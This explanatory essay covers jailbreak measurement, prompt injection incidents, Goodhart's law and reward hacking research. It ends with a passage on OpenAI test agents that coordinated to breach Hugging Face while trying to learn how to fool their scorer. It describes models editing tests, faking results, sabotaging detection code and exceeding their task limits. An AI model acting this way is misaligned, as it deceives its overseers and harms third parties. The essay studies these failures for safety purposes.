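Grading errors cannot easily explain the results for the two weaker models. Checks by hand showed that the automated grader counted only 2.3 percent of failures as successes, too few to push an attack past the 75 percent mark. The grader missed about 24 percent of real successes, so the true counts may be higher. The models had to give specific and usable instructions, but the researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate.

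The dollar figures cover a search with FAR.AI's own toolkit, which an attacker would first have to build, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that they aren't market prices. Hiring an expert can also be cheaper than random search. At $200 an hour, the seven hours AISI spent attacking its better-defended model would cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower limit for the two strongest models, though AISI was attacking a different model.

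What does a zero in the table establish? If 0.3 percent of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5 percent of the time:

(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

If the sample was representative, the test can therefore rule out a share much above 0.3 percent. But the toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so a team that finds nothing could still have missed 300,000 that work.

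FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run on this scale. The same test found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although AISI had broken the model in six hours. OpenAI's updates between the two tests may explain part of the difference, but AISI could also adapt its attack to this one model. RedDarwin's adaptive attacks also succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a zero in the table.

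### From one attempt to fifty

The rates on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* look reassuring. For requests about chemical weapons in November 2026, the chance of a break within one attempt was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can usually try again, however. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one break in 50 is

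1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 ≈ 51 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra

1 − (1 − 0.057)^50 ≈ 95 percent for Gemini 4 Neon

The weaker model is four times as likely as the stronger one to fail on a single attempt, but less than twice as likely to fail at least once in 50 attempts, because over that many attempts both models are likely to fail.

Real attempts aren't independent, for several reasons. One is that some attacks never work on a given model. Suppose that half the attackers use a method that never works and the other half use one that works 2.8 percent of the time. The average is still 1.4 percent per attempt, but only 38 percent of attackers succeed within 50 attempts. In the extreme case, 1.4 percent of attackers have a method that always works and the rest have one that never does, so 50 attempts are no better than one.

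An attacker who learns from feedback has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Models also differ in how well they withstand a long conversation. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested closed models with single messages and with longer exchanges, and the models ranked differently on the two tests.

The defender may also react. OpenAI monitors behavior across conversations and makes its models refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky. Fifty attempts from one account may therefore be less effective than one attempt from each of 50 accounts.

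The average success rate in the Hazard Hunt is a poor description of both the contestants who found breaks and those who didn't. Contestants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, and 2.8 percent of messages produced a break. If every message had had that same chance, someone who sent only 200 would have had a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one break. But Gray Swan reports that only 1,179 of the 4,508 contestants found any. Those who did averaged 133 each, and many of the others probably gave up early.

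Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in these numbers. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises testing to model developers, including companies like those on the tracker. Failures show a need for its services, but harsh results might annoy a client, so the direction of any bias isn't clear. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which is sensible but makes the rates hard for outsiders to check.

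### How serious a break is

A break rate counts every success equally. One jailbreak might produce a hacking tip that is already in textbooks, while another lets a beginner run an entire attack. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a framework for grading jailbreaks of safeguards against hacking. Kumari lists its four factors:

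1. What new capability the jailbreak unlocks.
2. How broad or powerful that capability is.
3. How easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice.
4. How easily others can find and reproduce it.

Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar framework when it put Claude Fable 5 back into service. According to IT Brief New Zealand, that draft also had four measures and ran from CJS-0 to CJS-4.

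The fourth factor is close to Littlewood and colleagues' measure of security, the attacker's effort. Combining effort with the damage a breach could do improves on using a success rate alone. The scores still depend on judgment, and developers would be grading failures of their own products. The Forum regards Version 1.0 as a first attempt and invited comments on it until December 21, 2026.

### Attacks outside tests

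Timm and colleagues cite reports that lone attackers used language models to plan shootings and bombings, and that the terrorist group Boko Haram used them in its operations. These cases don't necessarily involve a jailbreak, because much of what a violent person wants to know is ordinary information that a model will give anyone.

A clearer case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic believed that the attackers worked for the Chinese state. They got Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic is the only source for the estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. It also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, banned the accounts and warned the victims.

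This case is similar to missile defense in one way and different in another. A capable opponent found inputs that defeated the safeguards in actual use, so no laboratory test was needed to show that this was possible. But Anthropic was running the model on its own computers, so it could see the attack and stop it.

People have also planted instructions for AI systems in everyday use. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them, which shows that ordinary people will try prompt injection when they have something to gain. A determined attacker might do much more damage. A month earlier, the security company Aim Security had disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an outsider extract a company's data by sending an email, without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it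 had not affected any customers.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection for good. It compared the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form meant for a name or address. Programmers can stop that attack by telling the database which text is a command and which is only data. A language model doesn't enforce such a boundary inside its prompt. The agency therefore advised designers to limit what an AI system can do if an injection succeeds.

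OpenAI reached a similar conclusion that month in its post on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. It compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve the problem completely. OpenAI was selling the agent, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. However, neither organization proved its conclusion, and agents that plan every action in advance can already block some injections.

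Publicly known attacks are a biased sample of all attacks. The public learned of the espionage campaign because Anthropic detected it and chose to publish. Nikkei could find the hidden instructions because the papers were public, but nobody can search everyone's private email for them. Attackers who succeed undetected have no reason to tell anyone, and companies seldom publish lists of failed attacks. Public reports therefore show that these attacks happen, but not how often they happen or what share succeed.

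### Repair after discovery

A hosted AI model is more like the telephone network than like SDI, in that the company running it faces attacks every day, can study those it detects, and can change the safeguards for all its users at once.

A developer has to learn about a jailbreak before fixing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Prizes and bounties help by paying people to report what they find, but they will not persuade someone who wants to use the jailbreak.

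There is good evidence that fixing weaknesses makes AI systems harder to attack. The time AISI needed to break safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks came from companies that had been improving layered safeguards for more than a year. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and helped to break KataGo, has become less pessimistic about defenses, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

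Red teams have kept finding new jailbreaks after developers fixed earlier ones. AISI found them in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, after OpenAI had already repaired GPT-5.5. OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which can catch a fix that has stopped working but can't reveal a new attack. Davies said that his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, and he thought the problem was far from solved.

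These findings are consistent if fixes block the easiest attacks first. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum will now fail against the best-defended models, while a skilled team with a few hours will probably succeed. This is a gain, because the people who copy jailbreaks far outnumber the skilled attackers. It is little help against an intelligence agency, for which $14,000 is a trivial sum.

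Repairs also cause problems for honest users. IT Brief New Zealand notes that Claude Fable 5 has a wider safety margin than earlier models, so it blocks some harmless requests that its filters can't clearly classify as safe or unsafe. If developers keep widening the margin, the model will become less useful to people who write secure software.

The value of fixing a vulnerability after an attack also depends on the harm. A company that fixes one after ten small thefts still prevents later thefts of the same kind. But if someone obtains working instructions for a biological weapon, they still have them after a fix the next morning. Safeguards against that kind of harm have to work the first time, as SDI's software would have had to.

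Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download them, run them privately and switch off any filter. UK AISI reports that basic techniques can undo the training that makes such a model refuse, with few resources, and that the developer can't patch a weakness in copies it no longer controls. Removing dangerous material from the training data might help, because the model then never learns it. In October 2026 UK AISI found that this worked for openly released models of proteins, but that further training might restore the missing knowledge.

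In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that two leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. An attacker who can't get past the safeguards on a hosted model may therefore only have to wait for an equally capable open model.

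## When the AI system does the searching

The attackers in contests and red teams are people or programs outside the model. A learning system can also find weaknesses in the rule its own designers use to score it. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers rewarded the program for points, assuming that a boat collecting them would also finish the race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

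Reward hacking of this kind is also called specification gaming. In another early case, engineers rewarded a simulated robot arm for raising the bottom face of a red block, hoping it would stack the block on a blue one, but the arm turned the red block upside down instead. In another, GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, passed a test by deleting the file of correct answers, so that an empty output counted as a match.

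In these cases the scoring rule corresponds to the system under attack. Its inputs are the learner's possible actions, and its failure region contains the actions that score well but aren't what the designers wanted. Training can find that region by following the score, as in the 30-bit example, even when the learner, like the robot arm, doesn't know there is a rule to get around.

### Optimization without an opponent

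Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks designers should treat such a search much as they would an attacker. He argued this in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. The professional first points out that random inputs almost never trigger a rare failure, while an attacker who understands the program may find one quickly.

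The philanthropist takes this to mean that the programmer faces a cleverer enemy. The professional calls that almost right: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Anything that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined, even if nobody means harm.

The dialogue then distinguishes ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, from security mindset, which means doubting the assumptions on which the whole defense rests. A paranoid programmer hides the password file, encrypts it, and then worries about where to hide the key. A programmer with security mindset stores only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can use to check a password but not to recover it, so the defense no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

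Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to remove assumptions in the same way. Suppose a team assumes its AI will improve slowly enough for someone to step in if anything goes wrong overnight. The team could instead have the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for approval, so that its safety doesn't depend on a guess about speed.

His general rule was that an AI should never run a search that will hurt people if it succeeds. *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, applies the rule to an AI that its developers want to keep off the internet. If they only disconnect the computer, they are hoping that the AI will search for ways to get online and find none. They would need to have thought of every route, even strange ones like a radio signal that the AI produces by controlling how the computer accesses its memory. The entry recommends building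 an AI that doesn't look for a route and disconnecting it anyway, just as engineers put a containment building around a reactor they don't expect to melt down.

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes two ways to follow the rule. Designers can make the AI trustworthy enough in some domain that they would accept anything its search found, or they can keep it from searching in that domain at all. Both are hard because useful searches tend to include unwanted ones. A capable system looking for ways to fetch coffee will by default also look for ways to avoid being switched off before it finishes. If designers give it a goal of shutting down whenever people want it to, it has a reason to influence what people want. Arbital calls putting its principle into practice a major open problem.

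Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had a related worry based on the mathematics of training. Training can give good average performance on the situations it covers, but a powerful system that rarely fails could still do irreversible damage when it does. In 2018 he wrote that the difficulty of guaranteeing worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that safe AI might prove impossible with existing methods. He was most concerned about malign failures, in which a system stays competent but works towards the wrong goal, because these are more dangerous than mere confusion about something new.

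One remedy Christiano proposed was to train a second AI to search for inputs that cause catastrophes, but the search may stop too soon. In his example, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so a year of testing would find 24 failures. If a thousand copies of the system were then used for a year, and failures appeared at the same pace as in testing, they would run into ten more. Christiano also considered mathematical verification and looking inside the model for signs of trouble. He expected all three approaches to be very difficult but had found no convincing reason to give up on any of them.

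### Four ways for a measure to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways this can happen into four types. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one of them with a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone, and the same example can be extended to the other three.

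If a coach picks players by height, the tallest candidates won't be the best players, though they will probably be better than average, because height and skill are only loosely related. This is regressional Goodhart. In extremal Goodhart, the relationship breaks down outside the usual range. For example, the tallest man on record wore leg braces. Causal Goodhart is mistaking a correlation for a cause, as when a teenager takes up basketball to grow taller. In adversarial Goodhart, a candidate who knows the coach's rule might wear thick insoles when measured.

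Only the candidate with the insoles is an opponent. CoastRunners looks like the extremal kind, since points went with good racing in ordinary play but not in the lagoon. Calling the optimizer an adversary is therefore often a figure of speech, but Manheim and Garrabrant explain why it is apt. The size of the effect depends on how much power goes into optimizing the measure, and AI adds a great deal.

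It also depends on what the measure's errors look like. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang analyzed a simple model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024):

M = G + ξ

where M is the measured score, G is the true goal and ξ is the error. If G and ξ follow bell curves of equal width and are independent, half of a high score is real quality on average, no matter how high it is. Pushing M up wastes effort but still improves G. If very large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, and more common than very large values of G, the highest scores consist mostly of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that M and G can then even be negatively correlated among the top scorers.

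A grader with a rare bug has a similar effect. Suppose it judges quality perfectly, except that one answer in 10,000 is mediocre but triggers the bug and gets an unbeatable score. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers has about a 1 percent chance of getting a bugged one, and otherwise gets an excellent answer. A developer who uses the same grader to pick from 100,000 answers is almost certain to get a mediocre one, even though the grader still scores 99.99 percent of typical answers correctly.

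### Too much of a good score

Chatbot developers face this problem because people can't grade millions of answers by hand. They train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and then optimize the chatbot to score highly on it. Image classifiers have errors that a search can find, so reward models probably do too.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to check every result would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, optimized answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one. As optimization continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first, then leveled off and could fall.

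Their simplest method was best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favorite. The true reward, as judged by the large model, followed the formula

R = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the starting model would write. The coefficient a is the benefit of the first small step, and b sets how quickly errors reduce that benefit. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward is 0.9 at d = 1 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. At d = 10 it is back to zero, so the answers are no better than the starting model's, and beyond that they are worse.

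For best-of-n selection, d² is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 100 answers gives a d of 1.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives only 3.2. Reaching the peak at d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers, so nobody would get there this way with these coefficients. With a worse reward model and b = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, which a developer could easily generate. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead of choosing among its answers, so it can move the model much further from its starting point. The formula for reinforcement learning has log d inside the parentheses in place of d.

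The small reward model's score is still rising at the peak, so a developer can't use it to tell when to stop. Finding the peak takes an independent check, such as fresh human ratings.

Gao and colleagues' formula describes a model that drifts into a grader's errors as optimization continues. They warned against extending it to adversarial Goodhart, in which a model actively manipulates its grader, because the models of 2022 were not capable enough to do that. A system that could work out how its grader behaves might exploit a flaw immediately, without a gradual decline that developers could notice.

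### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks that computer security is a poor guide to training AI. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he points out that a security product that blocks 99 percent of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. He argues that a training method that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time doesn't lose its effectiveness this way, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, doesn't adapt to defeat the method.

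Pope accepts that users attack finished models, but he notes that ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would jailbreak it. He also thinks demanding a system with no bad inputs is a mistake. Pain or starvation could probably drive any person to act badly, and people with good values try to avoid such situations. An AI that tries to avoid inputs that would corrupt it should be far easier to build than one that no input can corrupt.

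Pope also argues that reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behavior that earned a reward, almost never creates a desire for the reward itself. Water reduces its potential energy by flowing downhill, but it doesn't dig out lake beds to get lower still. Language models learned to predict text, but a model told in a prompt that it can influence its future training data doesn't simply choose the text that is easiest to predict. Pope's remedy for bad behavior is to avoid rewarding it. He grants that this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

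That concession leaves room for Yudkowsky's argument. Pope's 99 percent comparison works for a single training run, provided that failure doesn't improve the score. But developers usually train many versions and keep the ones that do best. If one run in 100 produces a model that cheats, a developer who does 100 runs will probably get at least one. If cheating raises the score enough, the developer keeps that version, so selection favors the failure even though nobody intends it.

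Pope also agrees that a bad enough failure would create a real adversary, the misaligned AI, but he denies that the mere possibility turns today's training into a contest with one. Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating such an AI, and Pope says they disagree about how hard that is.

Yudkowsky's and Pope's arguments rely on different premises. The modest version of Yudkowsky's argument requires a measure that stays fixed while the system optimizes against it, and a search broad enough to reach the measure's flaws. It doesn't require awareness, as the boat in the lagoon shows. The stronger version, in which an AI works to outwit its makers, requires the AI to understand that it has overseers and to pursue a goal of its own across many situations. Pope's argument requires developers to catch most bad rewards and change the measure before a model learns much from those rewards. It also requires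 that whatever the model learns from the rewards they miss stays narrow.

People easily slip from the modest version to the stronger one. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that there are several distinct reasons for assuming the worst, and that people reason badly when they confuse them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) objects that a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares offers theory and parables where a reader would expect evidence. The three have a stake in the matter, since their company builds training environments for AI, but their complaint is reasonable. Experiments can test at least some of these premises.

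### Whether the search reaches the flaw

By 2025 reward hacking was turning up in the most capable models, on tasks their testers had tried to make robust to cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports on software development and AI research tasks given to models by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Some models edited the tests or the scoring code, and others got hold of an existing solution. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a faster version of a calculation, but it wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring program had already computed.

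According to Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking*, o3 hacked in 1 to 2 percent of attempts overall, but the rate was 43 times higher when it could see the scoring function. We would expect this from the 30-bit example, because a searcher does much better with more information about the target. But the comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the tasks with visible scoring differed from the rest in other ways.

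A flaw in the scoring isn't enough to make a model cheat. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to watch reward hacking emerge. The researchers had more trouble than they expected getting reinforcement learning to produce it. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to the next. When they trained models directly on examples of hacking, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried the habit to other problems much more readily than the Qwen models did.

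This is evidence against assuming that the search is broad. A model has to stumble on an exploit before training can reinforce it. If it tries a particular trick once in a million attempts and training lasts for 100,000 attempts, the trick has only about a 10 percent chance of ever earning a reward. More capable models may need less luck, because they can read the test files and reason about what would pass. NIST holds developers responsible for designing training tasks carefully so that models don't settle on unintended solutions.

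### Telling a cheat from a mistake

Test results alone don't show whether a model tried to cheat, because it may pass legitimately or try to cheat and still fail. Researchers have found several ways to distinguish cheating from legitimate attempts.

ImpossibleBench, which Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published in October 2025, uses impossible tasks to detect when a model violates its instructions. The researchers altered the tests for ordinary programming problems to contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so every pass is a violation. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the problems in one set based on repairs to real software.

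Zhong and colleagues also tried to reduce the rate of cheating. Hiding the tests from the model nearly eliminated it, but can also hurt honest work, since programmers use tests to find their mistakes. Letting the model read the tests but not change them prevented one kind of cheating but not others. Stricter instructions reduced cheating a lot on short problems and less on larger ones, and some models cheated less when they could stop and report a problem with the task.

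*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) kept the tests consistent but made cheating easy. An agent could write the expected answers directly into its program or edit the test file. To detect cheating, the researchers ran extra tests that the agent hadn't seen, checked for edits to the test files, and asked another language model to judge the code. The judge worked very well in clear-cut cases. The extra tests added little, which is mildly surprising because unseen tests are the traditional precaution. The commercial coding agents Codex and Claude Code both cheated openly in some runs.

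Programming tests are a narrow setting. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models longer jobs that required a series of tools. The possible shortcuts included skipping a verification step and guessing an answer from information found near the task. Some of the jobs are linked in chains so that researchers can see what happens as the work gets longer. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote an older collection of small grid-based puzzles as text. In the original puzzles, a learning program received only its reward, while a separate hidden score recorded whether it had done what the designers wanted. A language model can also be given a description of the task's purpose, so missing information is a much weaker explanation when it doesn't do what the designers wanted.

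METR described to o3 the kind of behavior it had seen and asked whether it would fit the user's intentions. The model answered no ten times out of ten. That rules out simple ignorance of what people want, at least when o3 is asked in conversation. It doesn't show that o3 was thinking about anyone's intentions while it worked, let alone that it was hostile to them. A model that has learned to maximize a score can state the rule correctly when asked and still ignore it during a task.

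### Rates in 2026

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways and that models increasingly cheat on tests. He cites, for example, METR's finding of a cheating rate of about 80 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on early tasks from MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. That rate may partly reflect loopholes that the testers hadn't closed yet. Rogero's conclusion also suits MIRI, which published the review.

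Gray Swan has a broader measure, which covers 20 models. It runs each agent through 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks, works out the share of runs in which the agent cheated, and averages across the scenarios. These are the results in four of its reports from November 2026:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
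| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |

The highest rate is 23 times the lowest, although Gray Swan dated all four reports within a week of each other. If cheating simply rose with each new generation, models this close in date should have more similar rates. The developers' training choices probably matter a great deal, though four models from two companies are too few to establish this.

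An average over scenarios can hide where the cheating happens. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent might mean that it cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A customer whose work resembles that one scenario would then see much more cheating than the average suggests. Gemini 4 Hydrogen must cheat in at least five of the 25 scenarios, because cheating in every run of four scenarios would give an average of only 16 percent.

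Cheating also distorts measurements of what models can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had to calculate the time horizon under three ways of counting cheating, and it did not consider the results robust.

How cheating is counted can change a model's measured time horizon a lot. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. If the cheats count as successes, its success rate is 60 percent and its time horizon is longer than these tasks. If they count as failures, the rate is 40 percent and the horizon is shorter. If they are left out, the rate is 50 percent and the horizon equals the length of these tasks. None of these options is obviously right, because the model might have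 been able to solve some of the 20 tasks honestly if it had tried.

### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

Pope's case depends partly on a bad reward having only narrow effects. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models and knew to be vulnerable. One trick was to make the program exit with a success code before any test could fail.

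With the documents, the model didn't have to discover the exploits for itself, which was the difficulty EleutherAI had run into, and it soon learned to use them. The researchers counted hacking as having begun when more than 2 percent of attempts in a training step succeeded by cheating. From about that point, the model also behaved worse on all six of their tests for other kinds of misconduct, although nothing in the training had rewarded those. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of cases.

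Ordinary safety training fixed this only in chat-like tests, which resembled the training. The model still misbehaved when it acted as an agent, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have thought the problem was solved.

Three measures worked better. The first two were preventing the cheating and doing safety training on a wider variety of situations. For the third, the researchers added a line to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in nearly every attempt, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. A plausible explanation is that a model learns it is the sort of system that breaks rules when it cheats against instructions, but not when it cheats with permission.

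These results partly support both sides. A flawed reward produced a model that worked against its developers in some tests, which is the step from a blind search to an actual adversary that Yudkowsky worries about. But a few words in the prompt prevented most of this behavior, which fits Pope's view that training shapes the searcher and that developers have some influence over the result. MacDiarmid and colleagues also made this behavior more likely by describing the exploits in advance and choosing environments where those exploits worked, so we can't tell from the experiment how often normal training goes wrong in this way.

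Giving a model permission to cheat does not stop it from cheating. Its customers would still get programs that pass their tests but don't work, and the developer would still have to find and fix the training environments where it learned to write them.

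## Incidents of 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their task

MacDiarmid and colleagues built a setting that rewarded cheating, and a model learned to cheat. In 2026 AI developers began to report agents that exceeded their limits without anyone having arranged it. On October 16 three American agencies, including NIST, named such events "control incidents". According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, a control incident is a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits of its task or of human oversight, when neither its operator nor an adversary directed it.

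The accounts of these incidents show that AI agents can exceed their task, but not how often they do, just as a report of one patient's bad reaction to a drug doesn't show how common the reaction is. The best documented case by far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably done it during a test.

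The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. Each task gives an agent software with a particular weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag, which proves that it got in. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. It ran them with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. About 95 percent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

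Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent). ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent cannot be solved using the intended weakness. Both figures could be right if models sometimes reach the flag another way.

Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another on a shared message board. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000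 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI reports that the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face confirmed that they also gained access to five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

### What the agents were looking for

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August report likewise describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

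Wijk and colleagues instead concluded, from the reasoning that the agents wrote down during their tasks, that the agents hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of the first message, agents had figured out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness.

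The investigators had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one:

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
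| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled about 60 percent of the agents as motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 percent by solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the labels in detail, and they add that the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might seek old records to learn how the scorer had treated them. OpenAI's account may therefore be right about some of the agents, but it probably misses the main motive of most.

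This matters to the claim that an optimizer seeks out what its designers overlooked. Designers can anticipate that an agent might steal answers, and they can lock the answers away. An agent that studies its scorer is looking for any weakness, including ones nobody has thought of. The boat in CoastRunners found its lagoon by following the points, but these agents couldn't do that, because each one stopped running when it submitted its answer and never saw the result.

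So the agents tried to create the missing feedback, a signal like the number of matching bits that the system happened to reveal in the 30-bit example. Some left behind small programs that would send the other agents information about the scorer after submission. One of these programs sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

The agents also made a serious mistake. OpenAI had never installed the check they expected, so an agent could have passed by simply submitting the flag it had worked out. Instead, they spent days looking for a way around the check, and attacked Hugging Face because the mistake made the attack seem worthwhile. Their search found several flaws that OpenAI had overlooked but missed the easiest one, because they were wrong about which safeguards were in place. This is evidence against assuming that a capable optimizer will find every flaw.

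Nobody knows whether the agents would eventually have found a trick they trusted. Many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control shut them down.

Some of the agents' actions are hard to explain as attempts to get a high score. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. A few of them had already seen their flag by illegitimate means and thought they had no chance of passing, so they had little to lose. Others wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective". OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this training led them to cooperate where they weren't supposed to.

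### Security failure or optimization

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an earlier ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on July 7, before the people in charge of incident response understood the significance of the messages between agents.

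Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses mainly on missed warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds significant gaps in monitoring and governance. SGGP describes a civil suit in which California similarly alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested risky models in an unsafe environment, ignored warning signs and misled the public about its precautions. On this view, the attack was an ordinary security failure because the agents used weaknesses that a human intruder could have used, and better security would have stopped either one.

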